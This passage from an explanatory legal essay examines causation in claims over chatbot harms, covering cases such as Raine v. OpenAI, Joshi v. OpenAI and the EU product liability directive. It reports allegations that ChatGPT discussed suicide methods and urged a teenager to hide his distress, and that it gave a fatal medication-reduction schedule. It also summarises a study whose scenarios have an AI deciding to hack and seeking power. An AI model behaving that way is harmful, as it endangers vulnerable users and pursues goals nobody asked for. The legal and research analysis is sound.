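English courts reached similar results by separating contribution to a harm from contribution to a risk.

In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steel worker had developed the lung disease pneumoconiosis after inhaling silica dust. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers. No known method could extract this dust, so the employer was not at fault for it. The rest came from grinders whose extraction system the employer had failed to maintain. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the worker needed to show only that the grinder dust had made a material contribution to the disease, meaning more than a minimal one. Since the disease develops as dust accumulates, both sources had helped cause it.

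*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) concerned workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos, and doctors could not establish which exposure had caused the cancer. Each employer could argue that the others were probably responsible, so every claim would have failed. The House of Lords held that each employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk of mesothelioma, even though some employers may have contributed nothing to the disease.

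The *Fairchild* exception is narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a hospital gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and he went almost blind. Excess oxygen can cause blindness, but so could four other conditions he had. The House of Lords refused to infer causation from the added risk. *Fairchild* left that decision standing because asbestos from different employers causes harm in the same way, while the baby's five possible causes harm in different ways.

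Ms. A, whose delusions about her dead brother grew while she was talking to ChatGPT, had also lost sleep and was taking a stimulant. If the three factors combined to make her ill, a claim would resemble *Bonnington*. If any one of them might have made her ill on its own, the claim would resemble *Wilsher* and fail. Her doctors can't tell which happened, and under *Wilsher* that uncertainty counts against the claimant.

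### Burrage and the words "results from"

A statute can require more than contribution to a harm. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerns Joshua Banka, who died after a drug binge that included marijuana, stolen oxycodone, two sedatives and heroin bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law imposed a minimum of 20 years in prison if death "results from" the drug a dealer supplied. The trial judge told the jurors that the heroin only had to be a contributing cause, and they convicted Burrage.

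Two experts testified that the heroin contributed to Banka's death by combining with the other drugs to stop his breathing. Neither could say that he would have lived without it, though one thought his death would have been much less likely. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction on that count because it read "results from" in its ordinary sense, which requires but-for causation. If a baseball team wins 1–0 on a home run, the victory results from that home run. But if the team wins 5–2, nobody would say that the victory resulted from an early home run that didn't decide the game.

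The government replied that at least 46 percent of fatal overdoses in 2010 involved more than one drug, so the but-for test would be hard to meet. The justices said that prosecutors often do meet it, and that nobody could specify how large a contribution would be enough. They asked whether a drug that made death 50 percent more likely would qualify, or 15 percent, or 5. They also noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" but had not. They left open the case in which the heroin alone would have been fatal.

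Under Wright's NESS test, a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. By that test, the heroin probably contributed to Banka's death, since the combination of drugs stopped his breathing. *Burrage* therefore shows that a death may not legally "result from" a defendant's conduct even if that conduct contributed to it. The decision interprets a criminal statute, and in criminal cases courts resolve doubt in the defendant's favour and the jury has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. A court applying a civil or regulatory law could read the same words more broadly.

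### Foreseeability and the risk standard

Once a claimant has shown cause in fact, the court still has to decide whether the harm falls within the defendant's responsibility. Many courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and welders' sparks set it alight and burned a wharf. The judges accepted that nobody could reasonably have foreseen such oil burning on water, though anyone could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf. The ship's operators were therefore not liable for the fire.

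The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, uses different wording in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In its well-known example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

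We can apply the two tests to the woman who asked how to get mould off her tiles. Suppose the developer carelessly released the chatbot without checking what it recommends mixing with bleach, and a careful reply would have told her to use bleach alone. Here are three things that might happen after she reads the bad reply.

| What happens | Is the careless reply a but-for cause? | Is the injury foreseeable? | Is it within the risk that made the release careless? |
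|---|---|---|---|
| The gas damages her lungs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She runs from the gas, falls on the stairs and breaks her wrist | Yes | Yes | Probably, since people run from poisonous gas |
| Before she mixes anything, the glass vinegar bottle slips from her wet hand and cuts her foot | Yes | Arguably, since people drop bottles in bathrooms | No |

The cut foot is the freak injury. The but-for test can't exclude it, because with a careful reply she would never have carried the vinegar into the bathroom. Foreseeability excludes it only if the court asks whether the injury was a foreseeable result of dangerous chemical advice, and not merely whether accidents in bathrooms are foreseeable. A safe recipe involving vinegar would have created the same danger to her foot. The Restatement treats foreseeability, properly applied, as giving the same answers as its own standard, but the wording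 of that standard makes the right comparison harder to miss.

Both tests depend on how broadly one describes the harm. If the risk is "injury from poisonous gas", the broken wrist is a borderline case, but if it is "injury from gas or from trying to escape it", the wrist is plainly included. The description has to come from the reasons for calling the conduct careless, which in practice are found in safety tests, earlier complaints and the developer's own rules about household chemicals. If the injury is unusually severe, for example because she has asthma and the gas kills her, courts generally hold the defendant responsible for the full harm, because the kind of harm was within the risk even though its extent was not.

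The scope-of-risk test is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots. If a claimant alleges only that the developer tested too little "in general", nearly any injury can fall within the risk, since almost anything can go wrong across hundreds of millions of users. Alleging a specific failure, such as never testing replies about bleach, limits the claim to injuries that such testing was meant to prevent. Courts will probably have to require a specific allegation if proximate cause is to limit liability. Even then, there is a separate question of whether the claimant's own decision to act on the reply breaks the chain of causation.

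### The European presumptions

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new product liability law, will soon apply and changes how a claimant can prove the causal link. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even without fault. Covered harm includes death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to private property or data. A wrongly refused loan or a discriminatory rejection of a job applicant is not covered by itself, although the European Commission's guidance on AI incidents treats both as reportable.

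The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left a product launched on that day under neither set of rules, since the old rules continue only for products from before 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. A chatbot released before 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules, but according to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive, an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release.

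Governments have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Claimants generally cannot rely on a directive against a company until national law puts it into effect.

Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that the claimant proves the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then lets the court presume some of these:

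- **The defect**, if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- **The causal link**, if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with it.
- **Either or both**, if proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

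The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. The directive also imposes a duty of disclosure to support them. A claimant with a plausible case can demand relevant evidence from the defendant, and a defendant that shows it needs evidence can demand it from the claimant.

The presumption about typical damage would help the woman with the damaged lungs most. If she shows that recommending the mixture makes the chatbot defective, the court would presume that the defect caused her injury, because lung damage from chlorine is what one would expect of such a defect. The presumption would also cover the point that is hard to prove, that she acted on the reply. The developer could rebut it with her browser history if that showed she had taken the recipe from the forum the day before.

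Someone in Ms. A's position would gain less. The European Union's recitals tie the presumption to similar cases in which the defect typically causes the damage, and psychiatrists disagree about whether any such cases exist. She would need the presumption for excessive difficulty, which requires her to show that the chatbot's defect was a likely cause. According to the recitals, national law often demands a high degree of probability, and "likely" is meant to be easier to meet. That would help her substantially in a country whose courts demand near certainty. It may change very little in Ireland, where more likely than not is already enough, unless judges accept a probability below 50 percent as "likely."

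European judges have been wary of fixed formulas for proving causation. In a 2017 case about a hepatitis B vaccine and multiple sclerosis, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer causation from circumstantial evidence, such as the timing and the absence of any family history, even though medical research neither confirmed nor excluded a link. But it did not allow countries to treat a fixed list of such facts as automatic proof. This is roughly like weighing the answers on a Naranjo form without automatically accepting the total score.

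Chatbot claims may fail before causation is considered, because under the recitals AI systems are products but "information" is not. In 2021 the same court considered an Austrian newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Developers will presumably argue that a chatbot's recipe is information too. Claimants can make a good argument that the defect is in the software, which would go on generating such recipes, whereas a newspaper only carries somebody's words. No court has yet decided the point under the new text.

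### The directive that Europe withdrew

The new directive covers defective products. In 2022 the Commission had proposed a companion law, the *EU AI Liability Directive*, for claims based on fault, such as a suit against a clinic that used an AI system carelessly. The *EU AI Liability Directive* argued that AI's opacity, autonomous behaviour and complexity can make it excessively difficult, or even impossible, for an injured person to prove fault and the causal link.

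Their remedy addressed only the link between the defendant's fault and the system's output. If the claimant proved the fault and proved that the output had caused the damage, and if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would presume that it had. The recitals excluded cases in which the system had only given information or advice and a person then made the decision, on the ground that such harm can be traced to a human act in the ordinary way. The presumption would not have covered most of the chatbot injuries discussed so far.

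The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so each country's own law still governs fault claims. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, has since interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. Later in October, Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

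### Two Californian statutes

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". California has not changed the burden of proof, and defendants may still present other evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault.

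California's legislature banned the defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously before any court had ruled on it. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, calls the measure largely pre-emptive and illustrates it with a hypothetical company that skips safety protocols and never tests how its navigation software handles construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and hits a pedestrian. The accident would not have happened but for the defective software, and road closures are common, so both factual and proximate cause are established. The ban prevents the company from arguing that the software decided to accelerate.

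TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill would in effect impose strict liability and remove arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text expressly preserves those arguments, which answers most of the objection. It is harder to tell which arguments the law forbids, because the staff analysis describes the claim that an AI system acted unforeseeably as one the bill seeks to rule out, yet the law allows evidence about foreseeability. The same evidence may support both the permitted argument that nobody could have predicted an output and the forbidden argument that the model produced it by itself. In practice, the ban probably stops defendants from treating a model as an independent actor whose choice breaks the chain of causation.

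SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, covers safety plans and incident reports, and its causal wording is looser. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of certain things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

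The law doesn't define "materially contribute". Courts could give "material" the sense it has in *Bonnington*, where any contribution that is more than minimal is enough, or the more demanding sense it often has in statutes. On either reading, a developer can't escape liability by pointing out that the attackers had other helpers.

One exclusion partly restores the argument that the attackers would have found the information elsewhere. A risk from information that a model outputs doesn't count if the information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the large general-purpose kind that powers chatbots. The exclusion applies without proof that the attackers would have found, believed and used the other source. A developer could therefore rely on a forum post containing the same recipe, but not on a rival chatbot's output.

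SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of material contribution, but its reporting duties use different words. Developers must report harm "resulting from" a catastrophic risk that materialises, and unauthorised access to a model's weights that "results in" death or injury. Read as in *Burrage*, those words require but-for causation. A developer could then have to plan for a risk because its model would materially contribute to deaths, yet argue afterwards that the deaths were not reportable because they would have happened anyway. The difference in wording supports that argument, just as Congress's failure to write "contributes to" helped Burrage. However, the first reporting duty refers back to the definition of catastrophic risk, and so to material contribution. Reporting duties are also meant to provide early warning, and that purpose gives little reason to read them strictly.

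### Whether opacity should lighten the claimant's burden

The main argument for easing the claimant's burden of proof is that the developer holds the logs, test results and training records, and understands them. If the claimant bears the whole burden, a developer gains by keeping poor records, because missing evidence counts against the injured person. The European rules reverse that incentive by presuming that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence or the product lacks the logging that the law requires.

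There is also an argument from deterrence. If 30 chatbot users have psychotic episodes and about 20 of them would have fallen ill anyway, as in the earlier example, none of the 30 can show without further evidence that the chatbot probably caused their illness, so all of them lose. The developer pays nothing for at least 10 illnesses, and because it can expect the same result next year, liability gives it little reason to prevent more of them.

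The same figures also provide the best argument against presuming causation. If a court presumed causation for all 30 illnesses and the developer could not rebut it, the developer would pay for up to 20 that it may have had no part in. A presumption shifts the burden of uncertainty from one side to the other without reducing the uncertainty. That is fair only if the side that now bears the burden could have reduced the uncertainty or was already shown to be at fault. The European rule for typical damage partly meets this condition, because the claimant must first establish a defect.

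*Rutherford* also suggests that courts should shift the burden only when necessary. The California Supreme Court found that asbestos claimants didn't need a shift once it was clear that they didn't have to trace individual fibres. An AI claimant might likewise need only to be excused from explaining the inside of a neural network. The European recitals expressly excuse a claimant who pleads excessive difficulty from explaining the system's characteristics or why they make causation hard to prove.

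But in many chatbot cases, the reply is available in full, and the uncertainty is about whether the user believed it and acted on it rather than how the model produced it. The developer has no special access to that information, and often has less than the user, who has the browser history, the messages to friends and the memory of the day. Easing the burden of proof because machine learning is complex makes sense for the link from the developer's carelessness to the output, which is where the withdrawn European proposal put its presumption. It makes much less sense for the link from the output to the user's decision, where it is better to have both sides disclose what they have. If the user has died, the developer's logs may be the only record left, and if those logs are missing, the argument for a presumption becomes strong again.

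## When a person decides between the output and the harm

In most chatbot cases, a person acts between the output and the harm. Lawyers call this an *intervening act*. If a court decides that the act relieves the earlier party of responsibility, it calls the act a *superseding cause* and says that it broke the chain of causation.

Courts call a later act a "superseding" cause when it relieves an earlier actor of liability. If a caretaker leaves a door unlocked and a burglar walks in, the unlocked door contributed to the burglary whether or not a court makes the caretaker pay. An investigator can likewise accept that a user's choice was a superseding cause in law and still list the chatbot's output among the causes of the harm.

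Courts have two main ways to decide whether a choice breaks the chain. Hart and Honoré, the legal philosophers on whose work Wright built the NESS test, focus on the last person to act. In their view, a free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain, but an act done under pressure, in a disturbed state of mind or by mistake may not. The American Law Institute's Restatements focus instead on the earlier party's duty. If the earlier conduct was careless because it risked the later act, the later act is no excuse. The first approach clears the caretaker because the burglar acted freely, but the second doesn't because locking the door was meant to keep burglars out.

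### Suicide

Courts long treated suicide as the clearest case of a choice that breaks the chain of causation. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision became mentally disturbed and killed himself eight months later. The U.S. Supreme Court held that his own act, not the railway's carelessness, was the proximate cause of his death.

Later courts made exceptions, including one for defendants who brought about the state of mind that led to the suicide. Under the Californian decision *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a person who intentionally causes serious distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A careless person is liable only if the carelessness left the victim with an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory machine badly injured an English worker, who became severely depressed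 and killed himself six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death because the depression had taken away his capacity to make a free and informed decision.

Another exception applies to people with a duty to prevent suicide, such as jailers and hospitals. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a man whom a doctor had found to be of sound mind killed himself in a police cell. The House of Lords held that his act did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to guard against it. It halved the damages because he shared responsibility.

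Some courts go further and apply the ordinary test of whether the suicide was foreseeable. Tennessee's Supreme Court did so in *White v. Lawrence* (1998), a claim against a doctor, and held that the answer doesn't necessarily depend on whether the person who died was mentally capable.

A claim against a chatbot developer fits the foreseeability approach best, because few families could prove an uncontrollable impulse from a chat log and a developer doesn't have custody of its users. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not licensed therapists had no general duty to prevent a suicide. Developers can compare a chatbot to those counsellors, but families can answer that the counsellors had not designed and sold a product.

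### When words contribute to a death

*Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts criminal case, tested whether words alone can cause a suicide. Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, 18, died in 2014. She had urged him by text message for days to kill himself. He stopped during the attempt, and when they spoke by phone, Carter told him to continue. She then neither called for help nor told him to stop.

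In 2017 the trial judge convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter. He treated Roy as the cause of his own actions until Roy stopped. In the judge's view, only Carter's instruction after that point, together with her failure to get help, caused the death. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. Earlier in the case, it had reasoned that her pressure could have overwhelmed whatever willpower Roy had left.

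The judge therefore looked for the moment when the decision was still open and asked what was said then. This method also suits chat logs, because a thousand messages about despair may have less effect than one reply sent while someone is hesitating. Nobody had recorded the decisive phone call, and the main evidence of it was a message Carter sent a friend about two months later. A developer would normally have its chatbot's exact words and the minute they were produced, but it would have evidence of hesitation only if the user typed something that showed it.

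*Carter* doesn't apply directly to AI systems. Carter knew Roy personally, meant what she said and was on the phone with him as he acted. A criminal court also has to find a guilty state of mind, and a model's output doesn't establish that its developer had one.

The 2022 inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old Londoner, dealt with material she had seen on social media. In the six months before she died in 2017, she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 items on Instagram, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The platforms' algorithms had selected some of the material without her asking for it.

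The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly Russell died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression "and the negative effects of on-line content". He found it likely that the content contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

Walker had to find it more likely than not that the content contributed to her death, but the contribution could be small. He didn't need to find that she would have lived without the content, or decide whether the content or her depression mattered more. An English inquest establishes how someone died and isn't allowed to decide civil or criminal liability, so he had no reason to ask whether her own act broke the chain of causation. His test was much like the one in *Bonnington*, where dust from two sources contributed to one lung disease.

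The evidence was stronger on her exposure to the content than on its effect. Depressed teenagers seek out gloomy material, so the number of items partly reflects her illness. The same difficulty arises with psychosis and heavy chatbot use. Walker's wording allows for this, because content can worsen the illness that led someone to seek it out.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* adds that the product and negligence claims cover failure to warn as well as defective design. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from leaving a sign his family might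 have noticed. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

These allegations describe different causal roles. If the chatbot gave him information about methods, it supplied the means, and the family would have to answer the objection that he could have found the information elsewhere. The alleged advice to hide his distress is causally more serious. If that allegation is true, and he would otherwise have left the sign, the output removed an existing chance of rescue, which a search result would not have done.

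OpenAI answered in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the teen's full chat history shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Its main reasons were that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also pleaded that he had misused the product. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy doesn't affect that defense, in which OpenAI blames the user.

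The earlier suicidal thoughts are a confounder, but they don't rule out a contribution from the chatbot. Roughly 13 million American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year and fewer than 50,000 people die by it, so something besides such thoughts usually determines whether a person acts. That may or may not be a chatbot. The 100 referrals count in OpenAI's favour on whether its system was careless, but what the chatbot produced in his last days, especially whenever he seemed undecided, is more useful evidence about causation.

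His history also makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, since he might have died without it. But he had told the chatbot about that history, which makes the danger easier to foresee. A newer suit concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several families, describes him as a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems. His lawyers say that the chatbot led him into conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. With fewer rival explanations, a causal claim is more plausible, although a teenager can hide an illness from everybody. But the lack of a known history also allows OpenAI to argue that it had no warning he was at risk.

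No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT contributed to any of the deaths in *Raine* and similar suits. The known rulings concern how courts will handle the cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order dated 3 February, brings the suits into one coordinated proceeding. The motion for coordination discussed eight cases, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion's count of five wrongful-death claims, over people aged 16 to 48. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed more suits in October and expect them to join the proceeding. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the families as learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

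The earlier *Garcia v. Character Technologies* won't provide an answer either. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died in 2024 at age 14 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the boy's own decision against the chatbot's part in it.

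### Crimes by users

When a user harms somebody else, the victim took no part in the decision, so a court can't reduce the claim on the ground that the victim chose the harm. But the user's act is a deliberate crime, and courts have traditionally been quick to treat such crimes as superseding causes.

Two American cases about speech and entertainment show the range of outcomes. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to win it forced another driver off the road, killing him. The court held the station liable because its contest invited that kind of reckless driving. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), families of children killed in a school shooting sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that the 14-year-old gunman had used. The federal appeals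 court found that his reaction was too unusual to foresee and that his crime was a superseding cause. A chatbot case would fall somewhere between the two, because a chatbot, unlike the radio station, responds to a particular user but seldom invites the harmful act.

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the victims, sued OpenAI and the accused student in May 2026. The complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges that ChatGPT answered questions that helped the student plan the attack, and that it should have had safeguards to alert someone that police might need to investigate. The student had pleaded not guilty to murder when PBS reported on the suit.

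The suit therefore contains two causal claims: that the answers helped the attacker, and that the failure to alert the police left the attack unhindered. As in the Tumbler Ridge suits, the second claim also depends on how the police would have responded.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied publicly that ChatGPT had given factual, widely available answers and had not encouraged any crime. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the gunman could easily have found the information elsewhere and that a refusal doesn't stop a motivated criminal. Another suit over the same shooting, *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation*, claims that he could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT.

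Both positions are stronger than they need to be. An attack that would have happened without the AI's answers might have had fewer victims or different ones. If an answer affected when or where the attack happened, it may have contributed to a particular death even though it didn't contribute to the decision to attack. This is more than the bad luck of a late train, provided that the answer made the attack more dangerous. However, FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much the answers influenced the attacker's decisions.

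In September 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the Joshi suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no means of knowing the gunman's plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The complaint had already alleged, in a passage CyberScoop quotes, that the conversations "cumulatively" gave reason for concern that he planned to cause harm. In October the widow argued in reply that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

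On a motion to dismiss, the court decides whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. It can therefore assume that ChatGPT's answers helped and still rule that OpenAI owed no duty or that the crime was a superseding cause. A dismissal on those grounds would leave open whether ChatGPT contributed to the harm.

New York's legislature once wrote a rule for such cases into the RAISE Act, its law on frontier models. The version it passed in June 2025 covered harm that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused a billion dollars of damage. Harm by "an intervening human actor" would not count as resulting from a developer's activities unless three conditions held:

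- those activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the human action was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them;
- alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

Under the clause, harm by a person falls outside the rule unless all three conditions are met, so the victim's side must establish the exception. The second condition is the hardest to meet. Some user among hundreds of millions will foreseeably ask for help with an attack, but a developer could deny that any attack is a *probable* consequence of releasing a chatbot. The third condition is more useful because it gives investigators a specific comparison to make, between the same system with and without a particular safeguard.

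The clause, which presumed that a person's intervening act cleared the developer, appears to be missing from the final Act. When the governor signed the bill in December 2025, she had agreed with legislators on amendments that substituted wording modelled on California's SB 53. The test in that wording is material contribution, and it covers expert help with a biological weapon, where a human attacker nearly always acts between the help and the deaths. The final text therefore takes such a person's involvement for granted.

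### Advice that somebody follows

A person who follows bad advice usually doesn't intend the harm. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 sued OpenAI in California that October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes their allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, and was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers another case, in which a pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

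On Hart and Honoré's approach, the argument that a person's decision broke the causal chain is weakest when she wrongly believed the output was safe. A woman who follows a chatbot's schedule for taking fewer pills because she believes it is safe has not made an informed choice to risk her life. The duty approach leads to the same result, since the duty to take care over medical advice exists because people act on it. If the chatbot had clearly warned her that the schedule could kill her and that she should see a neurologist first, a court could more easily treat the decision as her own.

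The parents still need to show that she followed the schedule, that taking less medicine led to her death, and that she wouldn't have done much the same thing without the chatbot. Pharmacy records, leftover pills and a blood test may settle whether she followed the schedule. Whether taking less medicine led to her death is less certain, because people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine as prescribed, though the risk is much lower when the medicine controls their seizures.

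The third point depends on when she decided to cut down. If ChatGPT persuaded her that she didn't need the medicine, the comparison is with staying on the full dose, and ChatGPT's contribution is large. If she had already decided and asked only how to do it, she might otherwise have stopped all at once, which is usually more dangerous than reducing the dose gradually. A bad schedule could then have been no worse than what she would have done alone. But ChatGPT could also have urged her to call her doctor, and a court that thinks it should have will compare her death with what would have happened if it had.

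### The argument that choice breaks the chain

Developers' defences in all three kinds of case draw on one argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The person freely chose the harmful act, and a free choice has no cause outside the person who makes it.
2. Nobody could have foreseen that this person would make that choice.
3. Responsibility for a freely chosen act belongs entirely to the person who chose it.
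4. So the output did not cause the harm, and its developer does not have to answer for it.

Only premise 1 supports the first half of the conclusion. If premises 2 and 3 were true, they would excuse the developer, but the output could still have contributed to the harm.

Premise 1 is mistaken because a free choice can still be influenced. People choose for reasons, many of which come from other people. An adviser who persuades a client to sell a house has affected the sale, even though the client was free to refuse. In the five months after the comedian Robin Williams died by suicide in 2014, suicides in the United States were about 10 percent above the expected level. The usual explanation is heavy news coverage, but reading the news did not take away anyone's capacity to choose.

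That reply establishes only general causation, and with so many users, some will act after a conversation that made no difference to them.

A better version of premise 1 is that the person had already decided and the output changed nothing. If earlier notes, purchases or messages show this, the claim fails completely, but a developer can't establish it merely by pointing out that the user was an adult.

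Premise 2 often holds for an individual user but not for users as a group. OpenAI has published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it can foresee that vulnerable people will read its model's replies. Courts generally ask whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, and a developer can design for vulnerable users without knowing who they are.

Being able to foresee harm in a group of users helps less when the alleged failure was not alerting the police. Suppose, using invented figures, that 850 of 850 million users are planning an attack, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. It would flag 765 real planners and about 85,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 percent of alerts would be right. OpenAI's argument that it could not have known is therefore much stronger against the claim that it should have reported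 the gunman than against a claim that its model should have answered more carefully. However, a long series of alarming conversations with one user could be far better evidence than a single flag.

Premise 3 assumes that only one person can be responsible for a harm, but responsibility can be shared. The man in *Reeves* and the police were both responsible for his death, and a burglar's guilt doesn't reduce the caretaker's responsibility for the door. The premise is more convincing when an informed adult uses a chatbot to carry out his own plan, because few people would then hold the developer responsible for much of the harm. But this only supports giving the developer a small share of the responsibility, and the chatbot could still have contributed to the harm.

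A more serious objection is that if influence is enough for contribution, as these replies imply, a songwriter contributes to whatever listeners do under the influence of a song. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's music for their 19-year-old son's suicide. A California appeals court dismissed the claim, holding that his death was not a foreseeable result of the music and that free speech protected the music. The right response is to accept that a song can contribute and to decide liability by the rules on duty, foreseeability and speech. A chatbot is also in a different position under those rules, because its reply follows the user's own account of his state of mind and can differ from user to user, whereas Osbourne had no way of knowing who was listening.

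### How people divide causality between a human and an AI

Jurors will eventually decide some of these cases, and their intuitions about choice may matter as much as the legal tests. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments in Britain and the United States, with 50 people in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a story in which a person and an AI system were both involved in hacking bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and foreseeability, and rated how likely the loss would have been without that party. The two parties' ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

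The first three experiments changed who gave the instruction and who decided on the crime. The table shows the average causality ratings.

| What happened in the story | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the hacking and the AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| The human asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI sets its own goal, seeking power, and hacks | 48 | 78 |
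| The AI orders the hacking and the human carries it out | 84 | 56 |
| The AI asks for money and the human decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

The first row is a case of misuse, and the next two are cases of misalignment, in which the system pursues harmful means or ends that nobody asked for. Participants attributed more causality to whichever party had decided on the crime. When both had knowingly taken part, they attributed more to the human, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. The AI had more freedom in the third story than in the second, but this made no significant difference.

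The ratings did not simply follow the but-for test. In the first story, participants thought the loss was about as unlikely without the human (24) as without the AI (22), yet they rated the human 20 points more causal. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as lacking autonomy. Intention and control affected judgements that were supposed to be about causes.

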